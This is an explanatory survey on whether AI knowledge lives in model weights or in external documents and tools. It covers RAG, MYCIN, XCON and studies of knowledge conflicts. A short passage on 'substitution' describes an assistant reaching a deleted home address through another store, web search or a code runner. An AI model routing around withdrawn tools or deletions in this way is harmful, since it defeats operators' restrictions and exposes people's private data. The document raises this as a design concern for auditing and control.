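# Keeping AI Knowledge in Documents and Tools or in Model Weights: What Each Choice Lets People Control

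## Where a language model's knowledge is kept, and four ways to control it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The information in its answers can come from its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. It can also come from text that the surrounding system adds to the model's input while it is answering, such as a passage from a manual, a row from a database, or the results of a web search. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state or do from its weights alone, with no document or tool. An *external store* is any collection outside the weights, such as documents, a database, or an index, that a system consults while answering. A *tool* is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine or a code runner.

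Where to keep knowledge depends on cost, accuracy, and what people may want to do with the knowledge later. They may need to find out what a system holds about a patient, correct a price, keep a personnel file from most of the staff, or delete a name because a court ordered it. Engineers faced a version of this choice in the 1970s, when the medical program MYCIN and other expert systems kept their knowledge base separate from the code that reasoned with it. Language models merged the two again, and retrieval and tools partly separate them.

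### How training leaves facts in the weights

During training, a computer feeds the model text and compares its prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After enough text, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It learned that fact through many small adjustments, without anyone entering it, and the same adjustments also produced its spelling, its grammar and whatever skill it has at arithmetic or code.

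Language models learn facts gradually. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers added invented facts to the training text and found that knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates and faded unless the fact appeared again. The models that *LMEnt* (2025) covers learned and forgot facts throughout training, losing some that had appeared more than a thousand times and picking up some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Storage in the weights is also limited. *KARLA* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits of factual storage per weight, or a little under two gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights, and coverage of rarely mentioned people and things is uneven.

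A language model uses many weights in sequence to retrieve a fact. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces how open models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, answer questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" Each token of the question becomes a long list of numbers that passes through successive layers, 36 of them in the main Qwen model. Each layer uses its weights to combine information across the question and transform the result. In Qwen, the list at the end of the question had a component that marked which country the question was about. This component grew stronger over the early layers, then began to steer later computation while the information about the continent was still forming. When the researchers reversed the component at a suitable depth, so that it pointed to the other country in a pair, both the answer and the later continent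 information changed. The process differed between families (the Llama model showed no sustained stretch of layers with this steering effect), so the details don't apply to every model, but none of the models looked up "Africa" at an address.

On the "knowledge neuron" view, particular components inside a model's layers work like a table of keys and values, and changing an entry changes the fact. Editing methods built on this view had some success, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the view an oversimplification at best, partly because the same methods could also edit grammatical behaviour, which suggests that they act on patterns of expression in general. According to work reviewed in *Knowledge Localization* (2024), several neurons can encode the same fact, and a single neuron can mean different things in different contexts.

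*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested models on the same facts in different formats, as an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to mark true or false. A database would give the same answer from one record in every format. But in 47.9% of the testable cases, a seven-billion-weight model had learned the fact in one format and could generally handle the other format, yet did not produce the fact there. The paper also reports a search, in a second set of models, for small groups of components that supported one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in one of these models, disabling such a group cut performance on its target by 29% to 89%, while performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. A fact therefore has a location only in a loose sense, because it has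 several, and which one matters depends on how somebody asks.

### One question, three systems

An employee of Norrvik Shipping, an invented firm, asks a language model who heads the company. Jonas Weir replaced Marta Lind as head in March, but the model's training text ends the December before.

A model on its own can answer only from its weights. If Norrvik appeared often enough in the training text, the model will probably answer Marta Lind, which was correct in December but is wrong now. If the firm is obscure, the model may invent a plausible name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both failures, staleness and hallucination, as well as a general model's lack of access to an organisation's private documents.

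*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means fetching passages from an external store and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which used a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages as the store. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, later published a guide for offices that run such a system over their own files, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025).

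Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages, and an *embedding model* turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The passages and vectors go into a database. When the employee asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and a search program called the retriever finds the passages with the nearest vectors. If it returns the March press release and a page from last year's annual report, the system adds both to the question and sends everything to the language model, which writes the answer. Some systems also show the documents that the passages came from. The system builds a new input for each question, without changing the model's weights.

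*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the two procedures as formulas. With $\theta$ for the weights, $q$ for the question, $a$ for an answer and $d$ for a document:

$$P_{\text{alone}}(a \mid q) = P_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad P_{\text{RAG}}(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q)\, P_\theta(a \mid q, d)$$

The second formula multiplies the probability the retriever gives each document by the probability of the answer given that document, then adds up the results. If the press release gets 0.7 and the annual report 0.3, and the model answers "Jonas Weir" with probability 0.9 from the release and 0.1 from the report, the probability of the new name is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Lewis and colleagues computed sums of this kind, but the systems in the German guide put the passages into one input, so for them the formula is an idealisation. Both formulas include $\theta$ because the weights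 help to produce the answer with or without documents.

A model usually gets information from a live database through a tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, divides this process into five steps. The application, meaning the software around the model, sends the model the question and a description of the available tools, here a look-up in a company register. The model returns a request with the tool's name and the input "Norrvik Shipping". The application runs the look-up and sends the result back to the model, which then writes "Jonas Weir" or requests another call. The model has no direct access to the register. Whoever runs the application decides which tools to offer, and the application can log or refuse a request.

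The system with documents will miss the change if nobody filed the press release, or if the retriever ranked other documents above it. The register is as current as its last entry, but it helps only if the model looks it up, and the model can still answer "Marta Lind" from its weights instead.

### Audit, update, restrict, remove

To *audit* a system is to find out what it holds and what a given answer was based on. For the Norrvik assistant, that means finding everything it could state about Marta Lind and, for any one answer, the passage or record behind it. An auditor can find what an external store holds with an ordinary search. A log of the retrieved passages shows what went into the model, but this only partly explains an answer. DSK cautions that how the model turned that input into its output remains opaque, and that nobody can trace why a passage received the vector it did. Weights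 contain no list to search, so an auditor must rely largely on asking the model questions, and Elhelo and colleagues warn that asking in a single format may give only a partial view.

An *update* changes what the system says about something, including what follows from the change. After a successful update, the assistant names Jonas Weir as head of Norrvik, names Norrvik when somebody asks which company Weir runs, no longer drafts contracts for Lind to sign, and answers unrelated questions as before. Replacing a file or a database row takes moments, but changing the weights is harder. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews studies in which training a finished model on new facts was slow and could make it give false answers, and in which a model trained on "A is B" did not learn "B is A". Editing methods aim at single facts, but Augenstein (2025) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between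 LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that they can change more than the editor intended and can erase rarely mentioned knowledge.

*Restricting* knowledge or a capability means denying it to some users or uses while keeping it available for others. A restriction works if the payroll office can get Weir's salary from the assistant but a warehouse clerk can't, however the clerk words the question. Access rights restrict documents by role or department, as they long have in filing systems. According to DSK, nobody can control which users can access which information inside a language model.

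To *remove* something is to delete it so that the system can no longer supply it, however a question is worded. The system should then usually *abstain*, meaning decline to answer when the needed information is missing, rather than invent a name to fill the gap. In an external store, each entry has its own address, so an operator can delete it, though deleting only the file leaves a copy of the passage in the vector database. For weights, there are two main methods. *Data filtering* leaves selected text out of the training data, so it helps only if the model has yet to be trained. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but the removal may be incomplete. Elhelo and colleagues found that different components can support the same fact in different formats, so an unlearning method aimed at one format may leave the others working.

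### Testing with the book closed and open

In a *closed-book* test, a model answers questions without the relevant text in its input. In an *open-book* test, it answers the same questions with the text. Only the supplied text differs between the two runs, so any gap between the scores must come from it. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right closed-book and 70 open-book, the text added 30 points. *NanoKnow* (2026) makes this comparison across a series of small models of increasing size. All of them scored much higher when given a passage containing the answer, and the smaller ones appeared to gain more, as we would expect if they had memorised less.

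Other differences between systems can distort the comparison. Lewis and colleagues reported 44.5% for their RAG system on a set of real search questions, against 36.6% for the best closed-book system in their table. But that closed-book system was T5, a different model with 11 billion weights, while the component that wrote RAG's answers had 400 million, so the eight-point gap reflects other differences as well as the effect of the store. The result also depends on how the passage is chosen. Giving the model the right page measures how much the text could help, while letting a retriever choose measures the combined effect of the text and the search.

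The gap between closed-book and open-book scores also does not measure how much the model did not know. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models passages from their own training text, which produced 72% to 92% of the gain that new text produced. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore comes from helping models use knowledge they already partly hold. The open-book score also includes some correct answers that do not appear in the retrieved passages. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still got 11.8% of those questions right, using clues in the passages, its weights, or both.

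### The case for moving knowledge out, and two doubts

People can read, change, restrict access to or delete a document in an external store without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such knowledge can be revised directly and that people can inspect what the system drew on. Singh and colleagues write that knowledge in weights, by contrast, is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. DSK adds that if the facts come from the files, an office can use a smaller model that has memorised fewer of them. The office may be able to run that model on its own machines and so avoid sending personal data to an outside provider.

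All of this holds for the store, but not necessarily for the whole system, because the weights also hold knowledge. Most retrieval methods add outside text and leave this parametric knowledge "largely intact" (*Co-LMLM*, 2026). Deleting Norrvik's old annual report does not remove what the weights hold about Marta Lind. When the supplied text and the parametric knowledge give different answers (a *knowledge conflict*), the model may go with the weights. Augenstein says that models often ignore the text they receive, although in her group's tests on more realistic material, outright rejection was rarer than artificial tests had suggested. DSK would like the model to contribute only its command of language, with every fact coming from the files, but concedes that current systems do not always manage this. It also describes a subtler privacy problem, in which the model combines personal data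 from the files with personal data from its training, and the answer need not show that it has done so.

The other doubt concerns *substitution*, in which the assistant uses another tool, another source or its weights to do what a withdrawn tool or source used to do. Suppose Norrvik deletes a document containing Marta Lind's home address. The address may survive in an attachment to an old e-mail in the same store, or on a public web page that the assistant's search tool can reach. If the operator then switches off the search tool, a code runner with an internet connection can fetch the same page. An employee who asks for the address may therefore still get it, even though each deletion and withdrawal worked on its own target.

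## MYCIN: a knowledge base kept apart from its inference engine

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Researchers from Stanford's medical school and computer science department began work on it in 1972. Its *knowledge base* was a list of several hundred if-then rules about infections and drugs, which doctors and programmers wrote together. Its *inference engine* was the code that chose which rules to try, asked the doctor questions and combined the results. Nearly all the medical knowledge was in the rules, so a person could read, change or delete what the program held about meningitis.

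### From a goal to a question

Rule 543, which Clancey (1983) reproduces in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, applies when the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system. When these conditions hold, there is evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* with a strength of 0.4 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 0.2. These strengths are *certainty factors*, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

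Suppose a 50-year-old patient with meningitis takes corticosteroids and is also an alcoholic. Earlier rules, working from the spinal fluid, have concluded with certainty 0.8 that the meningitis is bacterial, and the other conditions are certain. MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest condition, 0.8, and multiplies it by the strength of the rule, which gives *E. coli* 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Rule 535 covers alcoholics over 17 and gives *E. coli* a strength of 0.2, so here it contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The engine combines two supporting values $x$ and $y$ like this:

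$$x + y(1 - x) = 0.32 + 0.16 \times (1 - 0.32) \approx 0.43$$

Each supporting rule closes part of the remaining gap between the total and 1, and the order in which the rules fire doesn't affect the result. Certainty factors look like probabilities but aren't. According to Clancey, they combine likelihood with cost and benefit, because they also reflect how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

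The engine used *backward chaining*, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could settle it. The top-level goal was to find the best therapy, which required, among other things, considering organisms suggested by circumstantial evidence. The engine therefore tried every rule with a conclusion about such organisms, including rule 543, which depended on whether the patient was on corticosteroids. Rule 395 concluded that the patient was not on corticosteroids if they were not immunosuppressed, and rule 343 concluded that they were not immunosuppressed if they were not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. No rule could determine whether the patient was a compromised host, so the program prompted the user for the answer.

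In the consultation that Clancey prints, the doctor types WHY instead of answering a question, and the program displays rule 343. A second WHY brings up rule 395, and a third brings up rule 543 with a list of the conditions already established. After answering no, the doctor asks how the program knew that the patient was not on steroids, and the program cites rule 395 and the number of the question that led to it. The doctor can then see that the program never asked about steroids but inferred their absence from a more general answer, and can object if the inference is wrong.

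These explanations needed little extra machinery. When a doctor asked WHY, the program looked up the rule that needed the fact and the goal that rule served. Scott, Clancey and colleagues justified explanations in *Methods for Generating Explanations* on the grounds that experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. For an auditor, it matters more that the trace was the computation itself. Unlike a log of retrieved passages, MYCIN's trace showed every step between the doctor's answers and the conclusion.

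### An empty engine and an editor for rules

An engine that held almost no medical knowledge should have worked on other subjects. William van Melle, a member of the group, tested this by removing the medical rules and keeping the rest as EMYCIN, for "essential" or "empty" MYCIN. Adding rules about lung-function tests produced PUFF, which interpreted breathing measurements, and adding engineering rules produced SACON, which advised engineers on using a large structural-analysis program. Each project still had to turn experts' knowledge into rules, which practitioners called *knowledge engineering*. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes software tools for this work, some meant for the experts themselves. The engine worked best on problems that resembled diagnosis, in which a program gathers findings and weighs a known list of possible conclusions.

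TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis developed in the mid-1970s, was an editor for the rules. An expert who disagreed with a recommendation used it to trace the reasoning back to a faulty or missing rule. The expert then typed a correction in a restricted form of English, and TEIRESIAS translated it and displayed its version for approval. It also compared the new rule with existing rules on the same subject and, if most of them included a condition that the new one lacked, suggested adding that condition.

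On this evidence, Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote optimistically that infectious disease specialists could easily update and correct the system's knowledge. Experts could also delete a rule directly and predict the effect. If an expert deleted rule 543, the certainty of *E. coli* for the patient above would fall from 0.43 to 0.16, the value rule 535 supplies alone. *E. coli* would remain a candidate because of rule 535, but anyone could find that rule by searching the list.

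### The blinded test of 1979

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) fixed this in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from one county hospital. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight people had no time limit and could use reference books freely. With the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

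Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which they received in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and a prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the specialist's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
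|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

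MYCIN ranked first, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The paper's statistical test found significant differences among the ten prescribers as a group, and the table suggests that the low scores of the student and the resident account for much of that. The results suggest that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on ten hard cases. It also prescribed sparingly. Neither MYCIN nor the hospital's doctors missed a treatable organism, but the doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN failed to win over most of the judges in three cases because it prescribed penicillin alone when at least half of them wanted two drugs.

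Yu and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the knowledge base, which was current and covered meningitis in more detail than most physicians could. One case called for a drug combination that only recent issues of specialist journals recommended, and the rules already included it. This gives some support to the claim that separate knowledge is easier to keep up to date, but the study did not compare MYCIN with a program that had the same medical knowledge built into its code, so it could not show what the separation itself contributed. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, and Yu and colleagues left open the questions of its cost, legal position and acceptability to doctors.

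### What the rules did not contain

Clancey wanted a program, GUIDON, to tutor medical students with MYCIN's rules because he thought rules from human experts would make sense to learners. He found that much of what the experts understood was missing from the rules or present only in the way someone had arranged them.

His best-known example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the prohibition. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when the infection might kill the child. MYCIN could not work that out, and the WHY command could not retrieve the reason, because nobody had entered it. More careful interviews might not have helped much, since physicians asked to justify rules they followed often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively.

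Strategy was missing in a different way, because the rules only implied it. Rule 535, about alcoholics, includes the condition that the patient is over 17. This condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks, but it has the same form as the medical conditions around it. The order of the conditions also mattered, because it made the program settle whether the infection was meningitis before whether it was bacterial. The order of the rules had no medical basis. The engine tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when someone had typed them in, so MYCIN considered alcoholism (535) before steroids (543). The knowledge base also never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

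All this made the rules harder to change than the 1976 claim suggests. Clancey's group rebuilt them as NEOMYCIN, which stored its strategy separately in general terms, such as "pursue unusual causes". To do this, the group spent many hours with the original authors working out what each rule was for. Clancey also describes how the term "significant", applied to a laboratory culture, came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination. Rules that used the term still produced correct answers but became difficult to understand or modify. Adding a rule to MYCIN was easy, but predicting what else it would affect, or judging whether an old rule was still right, required knowledge that the authors had kept in their heads.

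Clancey later lowered his expectations of written justifications. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he describes them as rationales written after the fact. They help readers see why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove that the rule is correct.

### XCON and the cost of change

MYCIN's knowledge base was small, and its users were mostly the people who built it. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a program with a much larger knowledge base every day. This program, XCON, began as R1 under John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. It took a customer's order and worked out a complete set of compatible parts, a job Digital had already failed to automate with a conventional program. Unlike MYCIN, it reasoned forwards, from the order to the configuration. According to the teaching note *Configuration with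 R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and saved an estimated $25 million a year.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. By 1989, when members of Digital's team described what they had learned over a decade in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, XCON had 17,000 rules covering 31,000 components, according to *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z*. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. One person could no longer maintain all the product knowledge, so Digital divided the rules into modules for specialists and then designed a new rule language, RIME, for XCON's successor.

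The separation doesn't account for the whole maintenance burden. Digital kept changing its products, so any system that held the catalogue would have had to change too, whether it used rules, documents or weights. At AT&T, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) saw rates of change in some telephone equipment close to the 40–50% a year that Digital had estimated for its product knowledge. The design did affect how much work each change took, and *The KB paradigm and its application to interactive configuration* (2016) gives two reasons for this in rule-based configurators. Their behaviour depends on the order of the rules, so an edit in one place can have effects in another. Each rule also mixes a fact about the product with a step in one particular procedure, so a second task needs a second set of rules that repeats the same facts.

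Wright and colleagues tried a stricter separation in PROSE, the system described in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. PROSE kept nearly all the product knowledge in one module, which described what counts as a valid configuration and contained little about how to find one. Three interfaces used this module, one to price orders for sales staff, one to help engineers specify equipment, and one to check parts lists that customers had drawn up themselves. The software flagged many contradictions as soon as someone entered them. The team was judging its own product, but like Clancey it reasoned that knowledge is easier to change when the knowledge base describes what is true and the procedure is kept elsewhere.

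### From rules to retrieved text

The retrieval systems described in the previous section came out of research on answering questions from text, which also led to a similar separation between knowledge and the program that uses it. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), Chen, Fisch and colleagues paired a search program with a neural network that marked the answer in the retrieved articles. In *REALM* (2020), Guu, Lee and colleagues trained the search component and the language model together, based on whether the retrieved passages helped the model fill in hidden words. One of their reasons was that weights are hard to audit.

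Both systems answered questions by copying a stretch of retrieved text, so the wording of every answer could be found in the store. RAG, which Lewis and colleagues introduced the same year, generated its answers freely, so they could include wording that was not in the retrieved text. *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (2021), by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, described RETRO. For each chunk of text it processed, RETRO retrieved similar passages from a database of two trillion tokens. With 7.5 billion weights, it performed comparably on a large collection of text to models with about 25 times as many. Another section covers later models that use a fact database during training to limit what they memorise.

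Storing knowledge as ordinary text solved the worst problem of expert systems, the need to interview specialists and write rules, because a manual or journal article can go into the store as it is. But the engine that uses the text now contains a lot of knowledge of its own. MYCIN's engine could not name a single bacterium without its rules, while a language model with an empty document store can name hundreds and can usually recommend a drug. An editor who deleted MYCIN's rule 543 could work out the new certainty of *E. coli* by hand. An operator who deletes a passage about *E. coli* cannot calculate the effect, because the model's answer also depends on its weights.

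This would be hard to give up because the engine's knowledge helps make the store usable. If a document states the tetracycline rule without giving a reason, a good language model can supply the link to stained teeth from its weights, and can point out that staining matters less when a child's life is in danger. Clancey found that MYCIN lacked this kind of background. Reading any ordinary document requires a lot of it, including the knowledge that a person who has "stepped down" no longer runs the company. So the parametric knowledge that makes information harder to remove and audit also spares document authors from spelling everything out. A clean split would require an engine that had learned to read without learning much about the world, and it isn't clear how far anyone can separate the two.

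### Two proposals to separate them again

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different kind of knowledge store in *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). QNR stands for *quasilinguistic neural representation*. A sentence about tetracycline would become a small network of linked nodes. The links would serve as grammar, and each node would hold a vector, which can express a meaning more precisely than a word can. Systems would translate existing literature into this form, compare and correct the results, and collect them in a large shared store that other systems could search and reason over. Drexler proposed this because he considers natural language a poor medium for neural networks and today's large models opaque and error-prone. He argues that an external body of knowledge that machines can refine could make them more capable,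 easier to interpret and more reliable.

The main difficulty is that people can't read the vectors that make the format expressive. A doctor could read rule 543, but an auditor would have to trust a neural network to translate a vector entry back into English. That network would have knowledge in its own weights, and could fill a gap or hide an error without any sign in the translation. An operator could still find and delete an entry, as in any external store. Drexler was proposing a programme of research, not reporting a finished system, so whether a network could write and use such a collection at scale was an open question.

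Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had a different motive in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025). Worried about AI systems that pursue their own goals, they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without acting in the world. Its *world model* would generate theories to explain the data, and its *inference machine* would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The split is partly a response to limited training data. A single network has to learn both what the world is like and how to reason about it from the same observations, which can make it overconfident. If the two parts are separate, the world model can generate as many practice questions as the inference machine needs.

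To answer correctly, the inference machine would have to weigh every plausible theory, which takes too much computation for any subject of interesting size. The proposal therefore relies on a neural network trained to approximate the result. After enough training on questions from the world model, the network would presumably hold much of the world model's content in its own weights. If somebody then corrected a theory about, say, how an infection spreads, the inference machine could keep giving the old answer until further training updated it.

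## Updating a model by replacing its documents: the world-leaders test

If a system takes its knowledge from documents, replacing the documents should change its answers. Lewis and colleagues tested this in 2020, in the paper that introduced RAG. They built two indexes (searchable collections of passages), one from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and the other from a December 2018 copy. They then listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between the two dates and asked the system who held each one, once with each index, using a fixed template such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The retriever and the model that wrote the answers kept the same weights.

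| Index in use | Correct answers for the leaders of 2016 | Correct answers for the leaders of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

With the old index, the system named the 2018 leader for about three of the 82 positions. With the new index, it did so for about 56, without any retraining.

Even with a matching index, about three answers in ten were wrong, either because the search missed the right passage or because the model misused it. With the 2018 index, the system also named the 2016 leader for about ten positions. The old name may have come from the weights or from a 2018 article that mentioned the previous leader. A closed-book run would have helped show which, but Lewis and colleagues did not report one for these questions.

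The test was also easier than most real updates, because the researchers replaced the whole index, so no 2016 page remained to contradict the new ones. At Norrvik Shipping, somebody would add the press release about Jonas Weir to a store that still holds last year's annual report. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) describes a test closer to this situation. It uses 1,174 dated facts from the public database Wikidata, about relations whose values changed between November 2021 and April 2024, and 1,149 articles that confirm them. The system receives the articles, so it has to work out from ordinary prose which older statements are no longer true.

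Lewis and colleagues also asked directly who each leader was, but a full update includes what follows from the change. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests this with agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps, here with a search tool. One case concerns Viktor Orbán, who left office as prime minister of Hungary in May 2026. When asked directly, Qwen3.7-Max correctly answered that he was no longer in office. The agent also had to find European heads of government who had trained as lawyers and built border barriers, to invite them to an official working group. It searched for Orbán by name and received a Wikipedia passage that gave his second period in office as 2010 to 2026. The paper classes the outcome as a reasoning error. A fresher index would not have helped, because the source was current and the search found it. A single case can't show how often this happens.

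### Altered passages and opposite results

The world-leaders test used a model that Lewis and colleagues had trained to answer from retrieved passages. Later researchers studied how far language models follow a passage that contradicts the knowledge in their weights, and the two best-known findings conflict.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. Their software took a question, its answer and a passage containing that answer, such as a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. It then replaced every mention of Germany with another name of the same type, in this case Taiwan. A model that relies on the passage should now answer "Taiwan", and a model that still answers "Germany" is relying on what it learned in training. The researchers counted only questions that the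 model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They summarised the results as a *memorization ratio*:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer on 20 questions out of 100, the substitute on 50 and something else on 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

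The researchers mainly used T5, trained on real search questions with one retrieved passage each. It rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it often produced a third answer that was neither name. The ratio grew with model size. Models relied on their weights mostly when the answer had appeared in the training set. On questions from the training set, or with answers that appeared there, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million weights to 50% or more at 11 billion. On questions whose answers did not appear there, it was only 1.5% in the standard setup.

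Training also affected how much a model relied on the passage. Models trained on poorly chosen passages ignored the passage more often at test time, presumably because those passages had often been useless. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by seven points. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a model trained to read many passages per question. The model gave the memorised answer in under 3.6% of cases on one set of questions and under 8.5% on another, as long as the search reliably found passages containing the answer.

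Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They suspected that name-swapping produced unconvincing passages, so they had new ones written. They first asked each model a question without documents and had it write out the background to its answer. Asked who was chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, a model might answer Demis Hassabis and describe his career there. The researchers then chose a rival answer, such as Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. If a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, the researchers dropped the question because the model had no firm answer. In the final test, the model chose between its original answer, the rival and "uncertain".

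When every passage contradicted the original answer, the models usually switched. With two such passages on questions about particular people and things, ChatGPT kept its original answer in 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%. But when the researchers gave the same models passages with a name swapped, the models tended to keep their answers, as Longpre's had. After a swap, the other details in the passage still fit the old name. For example, one passage said London was the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. The same models produced both results, so the quality of the passage must explain at least part of the disagreement between the two studies.

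When the input contained passages on both sides, however, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 often kept the answer it had given without documents. It chose that answer 65.4% of the time with one passage for each answer, and about half the time with one passage in favour and two against. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B, one of the smaller models, chose its original answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last. The Norrvik store after a careless update looks much like this test, with an old annual report that matches the weights and a new press release that does not. These models date from 2023, but the experiment gives an operator a good reason to delete or label the superseded document when adding the new one.

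### An attempt to reconcile the findings

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the studies disagree because they tested different situations. When a model sees a single document, its response depends mainly on how coherent the document is. When the model must also explicitly consider its own answer, its response depends mainly on how well it learned that answer in training. When the instructions specify which source to use, they have the most influence.

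The author, an independent researcher, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. For each question, he took a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and stated it as fact in one sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed it.) The table shows the share of questions on which each model adopted the wrong answer. In the second column, the model had already answered the question when the user presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. The last two columns come from a smaller run of 100 questions.

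| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

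After giving its own answer, a model was more likely to keep it when the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and on 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. (These figures are from the paper's results table; its safety discussion instead gives 94.6% for well-known facts.) The user's instructions had the largest effect. The same sentence about the same film changed almost every answer when the user told Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini to rely on the document, and almost none when the user told it to rely on its own knowledge.

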